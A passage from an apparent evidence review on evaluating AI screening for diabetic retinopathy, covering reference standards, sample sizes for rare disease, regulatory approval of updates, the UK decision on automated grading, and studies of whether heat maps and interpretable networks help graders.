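Most remedies for hidden failures involve further testing, whether with a new camera, on a new version of the system or on a particular group of patients. Their protection depends on how much a test can prove. Even a large, careful study relies on somebody's judgement of which eyes are diseased, and it provides little evidence about forms of disease that few of its patients have.

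### Who sets the right answers

Experts often disagree about the same photograph. Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between graders had a kappa of only 0.40 to 0.65. In their own study, three retina specialists each graded 1,813 photographs alone. The specialists then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they agreed, a process known as adjudication. They agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate retinopathy or worse. Google's network and three other ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same photographs. The table compares each grader's results, including the network's, with the agreed grades.

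| Reader | Sensitivity, moderate or worse disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist, before discussion | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Network | 97.1% | 92.3% |

A specialist on the panel, working alone, missed about a fifth to a quarter of the 210 cases that the panel later agreed on. A majority vote still missed 25 of them, and in 22 of those the majority had seen no retinopathy at all. The 2016 study of Google's network used a majority vote as its reference standard, so some of its reference grades were probably wrong in the same way.

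The network found more disease than any individual grader or group vote, but it raised false alarms roughly ten times as often as a specialist did. Krause and colleagues had deliberately chosen a threshold that made it very sensitive. Allowing for that, they judge it about equal to an individual specialist.

A specialist also examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the agreed grade. In 69 of them, the majority had overlooked a microaneurysm. Another 39 disagreements were about artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion. A further 30 were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can be the only difference between mild and moderate disease.

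Some of these are mistakes, but others arise because the definitions are ambiguous. For example, the retina specialists initially disagreed about how close fatty deposits had to be to the centre of the macula to count as referable, and there was no correct answer until they chose a distance. They also agreed on more precise boundaries between the severity grades, and afterwards each described the process as more exact than everyday practice.

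The choice of standard also affects a network's score. Krause and colleagues tested a version of Google's 2016 network on detecting moderate or worse disease. Its AUC was 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades. Their improved network scored 0.986 against both, so the improvement looks larger under the stricter, adjudicated standard. Two studies can therefore report different scores for equally good systems only because their panels settled disagreements differently.

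This limits what "better than human" can mean. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 eyes are diseased, and that a panel finds 90 of them and wrongly calls five healthy eyes diseased. A flawless system would agree with the panel on 90 of the 95 eyes the panel called diseased and 895 of the 905 it called healthy, so its measured sensitivity would be 94.7% and its specificity 98.9%. A system that copied all 15 of the panel's mistakes would score 100% on both.

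When a panel's verdict is the standard, a system can outperform individual people by agreeing with the panel more closely than they do, but it can't outperform the panel. To show that a system detects more than the panel does, testers need information the panel lacked, such as an OCT scan or a record of what later happened to the patient's sight. Adjudication doesn't provide this information. Krause and colleagues had to infer macular swelling from fatty deposits, because a single flat photograph doesn't show the swelling.

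Better reference standards take more work, so the studies that use them are usually smaller. Macdonald and colleagues, writing on behalf of the UK National Screening Committee, accept the English programme's final grade as a reference standard. They doubt that expert panels or more elaborate imaging would be feasible in studies as large as they want, and they aren't convinced that either would predict the true state of the eye any better. The London study accordingly used ordinary grades for about 200,000 visits, while Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for fewer than 2,000 photographs.

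### Rare disease needs large samples

In the sample from southern India, the system missed none of the 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease. That sounds conclusive, but a system with a real fault could easily have produced the same result. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n patients is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a true miss rate of 1%, that chance is 23% for 146 patients. With a rate of 2% it is about 5%, which is the usual point at which statisticians stop treating a possibility as plausible. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

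highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 146 patients it gives an upper limit of about 2% on the miss rate. The Indian programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this severe, so at a miss rate of 2%, about 450 others would have gone home without a referral.

The table applies the rule to several clean records. Its last column shows how many people a study would have to screen to find each record's number of cases at a prevalence of 1%, which is close to the London rate for proliferative disease.

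| Cases, with none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | People to screen at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (proliferative disease, IDx-DR trial) | 17% | 1,600 |
| 146 (severe or proliferative disease, India) | 2% | 14,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1,152 (proliferative disease with macular damage, London) | 0.3% | 115,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |

In the London row, two systems, NEC and EyeArt, detected every case of proliferative disease that came with damage at the macula. The proliferative cases they missed were all among the other 826, in which the macula looked undamaged. Detecting every case of one form of a disease therefore doesn't establish a low miss rate on another form, even a closely related one.

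Comparing groups of patients takes even larger samples. Rudnicka and colleagues wanted to compare the three main ethnic groups on proliferative disease. They decided in advance that, for a given detection rate, the lower ends of the groups' 95% confidence intervals should differ by no more than one percentage point, and they calculated that this would require 200,000 consecutive visits.

The lower ends of two groups' confidence intervals can differ simply because one group has fewer cases. Suppose that 1% of visits in every group show proliferative disease, and that a system detects 95% of these cases regardless of ethnicity. With 20,000 visits, divided between the groups as in London, there would be about 78 cases among south Asian people and 34 among Black people. The margins of error would be about 5 and 7 percentage points, so the lower ends of the intervals would be about 2.5 points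 apart. With 200,000 visits, the margins would shrink to about 1.5 and 2.3 points, and the gap to about 0.8.

A study that pools all referable disease avoids this problem, but it can hide a failure to detect proliferative disease. The English programme expects graders to find more than 85% of referable disease and has no separate standard for proliferative disease. In the London data, a system that missed every proliferative case and found everything else would have had a sensitivity of 92%. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore propose judging systems by the lower end of the confidence interval for each advanced grade, within each relevant group of patients.

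Researchers can also collect rare cases deliberately. Macdonald and colleagues think such enriched data sets are useful for checking specific weaknesses, such as poor performance on photographs of eyes with cataracts. But the chosen cases may be easier or harder than those a clinic sees. The mix of cases also differs from that in the screening population, which makes specificity and costs hard to estimate. To measure overall performance, Macdonald and colleagues want studies that include everyone who came for screening over a set period.

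### Companies that stay away

Rudnicka and colleagues sent two invitations to each of 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit their software. Only eight took part. Google and the makers of IDx-DR, SELENA+ and RetCAD did not, so the largest English comparison provides no evidence about several of the best-known systems.

Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some companies may have stayed out of the study because they feared poor results, and that those that joined may have built their software on populations similar to the one tested. The results for a named system are still valid, since NEC's sensitivity in London doesn't depend on who else entered. But the study can't support a general claim that commercial systems match human graders. The veterans' study is weaker in both respects, because even fewer companies completed it and it reported results without the systems' names.

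Macdonald and colleagues report that companies' studies of their own software have sometimes given different results from independent ones. A company may leave out poor photographs, or choose a data set because it is cheap and quick to obtain. Macdonald and colleagues would prefer independent researchers to select the photographs, run the software and analyse the output. Independent testing also reveals practical faults, such as software that stalls partway through a batch.

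Rudnicka and colleagues compare independent tests of this kind, with standards and an analysis plan fixed beforehand, to the final trials a drug must pass before approval. Unlike a drug company, however, a company with European certification can sell its retinal software even if it declines an independent test.

### From the software to the whole pathway

A patient's result depends on the whole screening pathway, and the software is only one step in it. Under the proposal for England, software would replace the primary grader. Secondary graders would read every set of photographs it flagged and a tenth of those it cleared.

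In the simplified diagram that Macdonald and colleagues give of the new arrangement, a flagged patient returns to routine screening, without arbitration, if the secondary grader sees no referable disease. One person can thus undo a correct flag. Leaving aside the tenth of cleared sets that people re-read,

pathway sensitivity ≈ software's sensitivity × share of correctly flagged patients whom graders refer.

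If the software finds 98% of referable disease and graders refer 95% of those patients, the pathway finds 93%. If frequent false alarms make the graders less attentive and they refer only 90%, the pathway finds 88%, although the software is as good as before. In London, between 17% and 47% of flagged visits had referable disease, depending on the system. With the least selective system, a grader would look at about five image sets without referable disease for every one with it.

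Graders might also err in the opposite direction. A grader who knows that the software has reported disease may be readier to see it, because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. Software with many false alarms could then lower the graders' specificity too. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that hiding the software's result from graders might prevent this, and they want studies to measure the effect. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence, found very little research on how secondary graders respond to the extra sets.

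Small changes in specificity matter because so many people are screened. In 2021–22, England screened about 2.06 million people who had no disease or only background disease. If the specificity of the whole pathway fell by one percentage point, about 20,000 more of them would be referred unnecessarily, in addition to the roughly 70,000 people with referable disease. Macdonald and colleagues warn that the resulting queues could delay other patients' treatment.

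To capture these effects, Macdonald and colleagues outline a set of studies, beginning with large tests on stored photographs. These tests are cheap, put no patient at risk and let researchers compare several systems on the same data. They can justify a silent trial, in which the software runs alongside the graders in a working service but nobody acts on its output. A silent trial uses current patients and cameras, and it shows whether the software performs worse when connected to the service's own computers than it did on a research server.

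Only a study in which people act on the output can show what happens to patients. Macdonald and colleagues would accept a randomised trial or a comparison of results before and after the software is introduced. Another option is a stepped-wedge study, in which screening centres adopt the software one after another at planned times. The Tanzanian trial, in which attendance doubled, tested a whole pathway, but that pathway was very different from England's, so the results can't show how English graders would behave.

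Even a trial in England need not follow patients until they go blind, which would take many years and an enormous number of participants. Macdonald and colleagues allow researchers to combine a pathway's measured accuracy with what doctors already know about how often each grade of retinopathy leads to sight loss. Ophthalmologists understand the disease well enough for this to work even if no one understands the software.

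The committee also limits the task. Unlike the Tanzanian researchers, Macdonald and colleagues regard other eye diseases as outside the programme's purpose, because English patients are also told to have ordinary eye examinations. This makes the specification complete on paper, but whether it protects patients depends on how many of them go for those examinations.

### The place of explanations in the requirements

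Macdonald and colleagues mention explanations only in passing. They list "reduced explainability", the need for large amounts of training data, and the potential to change over time among the features that distinguish machine learning from older, rule-based software. They neither require a system to give reasons for its grades nor prefer one that does.

They do want graders, hospital eye services and patients to trust the output enough to respond to it predictably and appropriately. According to Retinal Physician, surveys of patients and practitioners have found support for AI screening, provided that people oversee it and staff communicate the results clearly. Neither condition requires explaining how the network reached a grade.

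The committee's requirements are close to Alex John London's position, which emphasizes comparative tests, prospective trials and a clearly defined task. But the committee is considering a pathway in which the software can clear patients on its own, while people check every positive result and re-read a sample of the negative ones. Its requirements therefore give weaker support to a black box that also makes referrals without human review.

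### Updates after approval

A validation study tests one version of a system, and the company may be selling another by the time a health service acts on the results. When the committee's advisers reviewed the evidence in 2021, the good British studies of EyeArt had tested version 2.1. The London study tested version 3.0.0 on photographs from 2021 and 2022, and its results appeared in 2025.

The United States has dealt with this partly through its rules for medical devices. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it created a new category called retinal diagnostic software and set conditions for every later such system. A company must test its system under the expected conditions of use and report the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. It must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, and show that its training for operators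 works. The label must warn against using the system to look for other diseases. The FDA receives a technical description of the algorithm, but none of the conditions requires a reason for an individual result.

Another condition requires the company to specify in advance what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Such a change would normally need a new FDA review. But since Congress amended the law in December 2022, a company can ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the request should describe each change, include a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. If a later update follows the authorised plan, the company can release it without another submission.

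A plan might let a company retrain its network for a new camera as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed limits. This makes useful updates quicker and commits the company to a test before it knows the result. But limits on average accuracy wouldn't rule out the unexpected new errors that Hatherley warns about.

British reviewers also expect regular updates, so the 2026 review recommends continuous monitoring. Re-reading a tenth of the cleared photographs would reveal a bad update only slowly, because missed cases of severe disease are rare.

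Comparing the old and new versions on all 1,978 proliferative cases in the stored London photographs would reveal the difference before it affected any patient. Macdonald and colleagues want a standard software interface, preferably open source, to reduce the cost of repeating such tests. Stored photographs can't reveal a problem that begins with next year's cameras or patients, so a service also needs to keep checking live results. Macdonald and colleagues suggest re-reading more than a tenth of the cleared sets when a system is introduced, as the programme already does for graders in training. They also want researchers to analyse every disagreement that goes to arbitration, to learn what kinds of mistake the software makes as well as how many.

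### The English decision

The committee first received a proposal to use machine learning in English eye screening in 2019. Its 2021 review found EyeArt 2.1 safe and cost-effective, but concluded that the evidence was too limited and too dependent on local conditions to justify widespread use. The committee received another proposal in 2024, and the external review of March 2026 assessed the research published since the 2021 review.

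The 2026 review concludes that some systems meet the accuracy requirement. It highlights EyeArt, Eyecheckup AI and NEC, whose sensitivity for referable disease was comparable to that of human graders, including across age and ethnic groups. It also concludes that the requirements for clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness have not been met. The reviewers found no study that replaced the primary grader with software, kept the human secondary and arbitration graders, and compared the final grades with those of an all-human pathway. They also found no study that measured vision loss and no British study of costs published since 2020.

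Costs matter because most of the expected benefit is financial. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their earlier estimate that software screening about two million people could save the NHS £8–10 million a year, or roughly £4–5 per person screened. They based that estimate on older software, and a modest rise in unnecessary hospital visits could use up much of the saving.

Scotland has accepted an automatic grader that is less sensitive than human graders for retinopathy of any severity, according to the UK National Screening Committee's review. That measure includes the mildest and least urgent disease.

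The reviewers conclude that the evidence is now strong enough to justify evaluating the software in the working NHS service, either in place of the primary grader or to filter photographs before the grader sees them. They want the evaluation to measure the effect on graders, referrals and costs as well as the software's accuracy. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) stated that the committee did not currently recommend automated grading. The committee invited comments on the review until 3 August 2026 and would consider them before updating its recommendation.

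## Whether explanations improve decisions, and what interpretable models cost

Neither the FDA nor the British committee requires retinal software to give a reason for each grade. If reasons would help graders make fewer mistakes, leaving them out harms patients. Researchers can test this by counting graders' errors on photographs with and without explanations, just as accuracy studies count the software's errors.

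### Ten doctors and a heat map

Google tested this with its own retinal network. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was training to be a retina specialist. They graded some photographs unaided, some with a bar chart of the network's confidence in each of the five severity grades, and some with both the chart and a heat map. The table gives their average results for moderate or worse disease, scored against grades that a panel had agreed on.

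| | Unaided | With the network's grades | With grades and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have moderate or worse disease, the unaided doctors would miss about 21 of them and wrongly flag 31 others. With the network's grades, they would miss 12 or 13 and wrongly flag 35. The heat map would help them find about one more diseased person but add about five more false alarms. These last two differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

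Heat maps look better when measured by how often doctors chose exactly the right grade for a diseased eye. An earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, covers nine readers and 1,804 photographs. Unaided, the readers graded 47.5% of the diseased cases exactly right. Seeing the network's grades raised this to 56.9%, and adding heat maps raised it to 61.5%, above the 57.5% that the network achieved alone. Two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the grades, and the size of the heat maps' contribution is uncertain because the margins of error are about 5.5 points either way.

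In the published ten-reader version, the heat maps lowered accuracy for patients without retinopathy (P = 0.006), who make up about seven in ten people attending English screening. Sayres and colleagues conclude that adding the heat map to the grades gave no benefit in most cases. The earlier abstract lists some exceptions: diseased eyes that the network was unsure about, poor photographs, and proliferative disease with signs that doctors often miss, such as laser scars.

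The benefit also depended on the reader's specialty. Ehsan Rahimy, one of the researchers, says in Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* that general ophthalmologists started below the network's level and reached it with help, while retina specialists started at its level and surpassed it.

An example in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) suggests how the grades alone could help. Two of three unaided doctors saw no disease in a photograph that the panel had graded as moderate. The network's top grade was also "no disease", but its chart showed some weight on "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the chart chose the right grade. The chart included no explanation, but it may have made the doctors look harder. Google chose this case as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

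At a conference in 2018, Sayres reported that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image, according to Nale (2018). That would add 40 seconds to two minutes for the four photographs of an English screening visit. But the doctors got faster during the experiment, most of all with the heat maps.

### How integrated gradients colours a photograph

The heat maps came from a method called integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It compares the patient's photograph with a baseline, usually an entirely black image. A computer brightens the black image in small steps until it becomes the photograph. At each step it calculates how much the network's output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter, a rate of change known as the gradient. It then averages the gradients for that pixel and multiplies the average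 by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline:

contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the black image, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full photograph). The integral is the average gradient over that range, and 20 to 300 steps usually approximate it well enough.

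Using only the gradient at the finished photograph would be simpler, but it can miss inputs that affected the output. For example, a toy network might have one input and an output that equals the input up to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0 and the input seems irrelevant. But as the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole output.

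The pixels' contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. For a healthy eye with a score near zero, they therefore sum to roughly zero, but some can still be large because positive and negative contributions can cancel. A doctor might mistake the coloured spots for lesions, which could be one reason the maps lowered accuracy on healthy eyes.

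The choice of baseline also affects the map. With a black baseline, the formula gives any black pixel in the photograph a contribution of zero, however the network uses it. Haemorrhages are dark, so this baseline may understate their contribution.

Other methods with equally good mathematical justification can give different answers. Suppose a network's output is the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output to the first input. An older method, which introduces the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". If a retinal network raised its score only when two signs of disease were present, the two methods could highlight different signs in the same eye.

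Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method so that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same map, even if they calculate those outputs differently. This is sensible for assigning credit for the output, but it means the map can't show how the network calculated it. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that they have not addressed how the features interact or what logic the network uses.

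### Heat maps of untrained networks

Doctors tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights something that looks like disease. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* why this can mislead them. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys everything the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change completely.

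| Kind of heat map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | The map changes |
| GradCAM, which marks the broad regions that matter to the network's last image-processing layer | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM, which combines the previous two | Almost no change |
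| Integrated gradients | The map looks similar, but its positive and negative values no longer match the original |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them and had to guess on new images. The integrated gradients maps changed, mainly in their signs, but still clearly showed the outline of the object. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for an explanation.

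The likely cause is that the formula multiplies by the pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues compare the maps that fail their tests to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Their main experiments used everyday objects, clothes and handwritten digits, but the warning also applies to retinal images. Haemorrhages and fatty deposits have visible edges, so a map that only traced edges would often highlight them, and an ophthalmologist would find it convincing.

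*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the test images. If a picture contains a single object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one.

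So the original test may have been too strict for some methods. But passing either version shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, not that the map is correct. The 2021 paper acknowledges that the correct map is generally unknown. Sundararajan and colleagues had already met this problem, since when a map looks wrong, the error may be in either the map or the network.

### Whether explanations expose bad advice

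An explanation would be most valuable when the system is wrong and the clinician can still overrule it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Six of the cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

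Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. Explanations seemed to undo about a fifth of that loss in accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have helped substantially or made accuracy slightly worse.

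Some of the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who sees a highlighted patch of bone in one X-ray still has to work out that the model is using age as a shortcut. A developer who looks through hundreds of highlighted X-rays has a better chance of noticing such a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. This supports Ghassemi's view that explanations are more useful for auditing a system than for deciding about one patient.

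Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Some studies that favour explanations could not have detected this danger. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit from explanations but tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people more likely to agree with it would have looked helpful.

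Across medicine, explanations have had mixed effects on clinicians' decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. Clinicians' trust rose in some studies and fell in others. It sometimes fell because the system was explaining incorrect advice, and in those cases lower trust was appropriate.

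Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They excluded 90 other papers because no health professionals had judged the explanations. Heat maps and similar methods mostly improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. In several studies, clinicians did better with explanations that showed similar past cases or named medical concepts. Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence fragile and rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

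Two recent studies differ on whether explanations improve decisions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, published in 2025, clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw only the system's predictions, and the other also saw heat maps and scores for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their overall diagnostic performance.

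The larger studies with a proper comparison group suggest that heat maps add little once a clinician has seen the prediction. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a far more favourable result, with heat maps raising radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and cutting their reading time by about a quarter. But only three radiologists took part, and each read the same 912 images twice, first without the maps and then with them. They would probably have been quicker and more accurate the second time anyway, so the larger studies deserve more weight.

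### Scotland's readable grader

In all these experiments, explanations accompanied a prediction. A screening service could instead choose a model that people can read directly, as Rudin recommends. Scotland's rule-based grader, in use since 2011, is an example. If it classified a diseased eye as healthy, a programmer could in principle find the rule responsible and rewrite it.

But Macdonald and colleagues report that systems based on machine learning perform better than the older kind. In the history of retinal screening, then, greater accuracy did come with less readability. This is a problem for the view that the two never conflict, although Rudin's claim about images was more modest.

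However, this comparison changes two things at once. The Scottish rules are readable and were written by people, while a deep network is opaque and learns from hundreds of thousands of photographs. The network's advantage may come from the learning rather than the opacity. A fairer test would compare two learned networks, one of them built to be readable.

Interpretable designs differ in how much accuracy they lose. Training a network to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input makes its gradients easier to interpret. But Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* that such networks typically lose too much accuracy to be acceptable in clinics.

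### A network that adds up small squares

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the retinal network in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* on 34,350 photographs to detect retinopathy of any severity, including mild disease.

The network divides a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping squares of 33 by 33 pixels. It processes each square separately and scores how strongly it suggests disease, producing an evidence map. The network then averages the scores and converts the average into a probability. The photograph affects the result only through these scores.

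As a simplified example, suppose a photograph had only 100 squares, of which one scored 150, another 50 and the rest zero. The average would be 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88% if the score for "healthy" is zero. If a grader sees that the first square contains dust, removing its score lowers the average to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The grader can see exactly how much that square mattered, whereas a heat map of an ordinary network gives only an estimate that depends on the method used to produce it.

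An evidence map with thousands of faintly coloured squares would be hard to read. The training procedure therefore minimises

classification error + λ × sum of the sizes of all the evidence values.

The second term penalises every square that isn't zero, so the network keeps evidence only where it improves the classification enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ gives a cleaner map but eventually lowers accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues chose a value that reduced accuracy very little.

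This partly answers Grote, who asked whether a built-in map is more faithful than one added afterwards. Here the built-in map is more faithful, because the network calculates its result from the map. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied Adebayo's method to another network that works patch by patch, and that network's maps changed considerably when its weights were randomized.

But the network is readable only down to the level of a square, because a deep network still produces each square's number in a way nobody can follow. A grader can see how much evidence a square added, but then has to look inside it and guess whether the cause was the microaneurysm or something else. That is much better than guessing about the whole retina, though less informative than the English grading form, which names the sign.

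The highlighted squares usually contained disease. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 photographs, and about 94% of the squares with the most evidence contained a marked lesion. Djoumessi and colleagues also trained an ordinary black-box network and explained it with guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed Adebayo's original test. Only 66% of the squares highlighted by that method contained a lesion. On photographs from a large Chinese collection, the figures were 97% for the interpretable network and 25% for the black-box network.

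The map also helped explain the network's apparent mistakes. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the network had confidently classified as diseased but whose reference grade was healthy. The highlighted squares typically showed microaneurysms, fatty deposits or similar changes, which the clinicians thought too few or too slight for a diagnosis. All 30 would count as false alarms in an accuracy score, but the map showed that many were borderline cases. Some of the reference grades may have been wrong, since the international scale counts even a few microaneurysms as mild retinopathy.

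### The price in accuracy

Djoumessi and colleagues tested both networks on ten outside collections of photographs without retraining either. In the table, "readable" means the network with the evidence map.

| Collection | Photographs | AUC, readable | AUC, black box | Sensitivity, readable | Sensitivity, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR (China) | 12,513 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 66.9% | 80.0% |
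| APTOS (India) | 3,662 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| FGA-DR (United Arab Emirates) | 1,841 | 0.789 | 0.816 | 81.1% | 76.4% |
| Messidor-2 (France) | 1,744 | 0.876 | 0.925 | 75.0% | 79.4% |
| Messidor-1 (France) | 1,200 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| FCM-UNA (Paraguay) | 757 | 0.936 | 0.967 | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| IDRiD (India) | 512 | 0.879 | 0.864 | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| DR2 (Brazil) | 445 | 0.922 | 0.866 | 66.2% | 66.9% |
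| E-Ophtha (France) | 434 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland) | 89 | 0.931 | 0.811 | 82.1% | 73.8% |

The average AUC across the ten collections is almost the same, 0.914 for the interpretable network and 0.911 for the black box. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that a network can be interpretable without losing much accuracy in a task like this one.

That is fair as an average, but the average gives the 89 Finnish photographs, only five of which show healthy eyes, as much weight as the 12,513 Chinese ones. The black-box model had the higher AUC in six of the ten collections and the higher sensitivity in seven. It also did better on new photographs from the same source as the training data, with an AUC of 0.935 against 0.904, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

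The Chinese collection contains 6,248 photographs with retinopathy, of which the readable network missed about 2,070 and the black box about 1,250. The readable network raised only about 40 fewer false alarms. In the larger Indian collection, APTOS, the readable network missed about 33 diseased eyes, compared with about 108 for the black box, and also raised fewer false alarms.

Neither network is reliably better, so a service choosing between them would have to test both on its own photographs. Some of the extra misses would do little harm, because the test counts mild disease, and a patient with mild disease in England would only be invited back. The table doesn't show how many of the missed eyes had something worse. It also doesn't show how the readable network would compare with the best commercial systems, because the black box in this study was a standard design trained on the same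 modest number of photographs.

### Faster and more accurate graders

A slightly less accurate network could still be the better choice if graders worked better with it. Djoumessi and colleagues had six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the study, look for retinopathy in sets of 60 photographs. A third of the eyes were healthy, a third had mild disease and a third had moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was wrong about a quarter of them, which made the test unusually hard.

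| | Unaided | With prediction and confidence | With highlighted squares as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eyes | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 11.7 seconds |

As in Google's experiment, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlighted squares seemed to help most with mild disease, but even there the improvement over the prediction alone could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Accuracy on healthy eyes again fell slightly when the explanation was added, though this time the drop could easily have been due to chance.

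The clearest benefit was speed. The squares cut reading time by almost a quarter, whereas Google's assistance had slowed doctors down. A few boxes around suspicious spots may be quicker to check than a coloured map of the whole retina, because a grader can confirm a microaneurysm at a glance instead of searching for it.

When the network was wrong, the highlighted squares had no detectable effect on the ophthalmologists' accuracy. Djoumessi and colleagues take this as a good sign, since wrong advice had misled clinicians in earlier studies. But each ophthalmologist saw only 15 such photographs per task, and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many they would need, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Advocates of explanation hope most of all that it will help people catch a system's mistakes, and the squares did not do that.

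The design suits early retinopathy because the first signs are small and scattered. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that its explanations may be poor when lesions cover large parts of the retina, as they do in advanced disease. The six ophthalmologists saw no severe or proliferative cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the squares would help graders assess the eyes most likely to go blind.

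## Why few high-stakes tasks meet the same conditions

Retinal screening can rely on tested accuracy mainly because of seven features of the task, each of which weakens a particular objection to black-box models.

### What retinal screening has in its favour

Technicians in the English programme take the same two standard photographs of every eye, so developers know what kind of input a network will receive. The service also decides when to buy new cameras and can test the network on them first, which limits distribution shift. IDx-DR gives a result only if the images are good enough, as The Pharmaceutical Journal notes.

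The service has also agreed on a grading scale and on what should follow from each grade, which weakens Doshi-Velez and Kim's incompleteness argument.

Another grader can check the labels by re-reading the photographs years later. That rules out the kind of error behind the asthma rule and makes it less urgent to settle how to weigh Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators.

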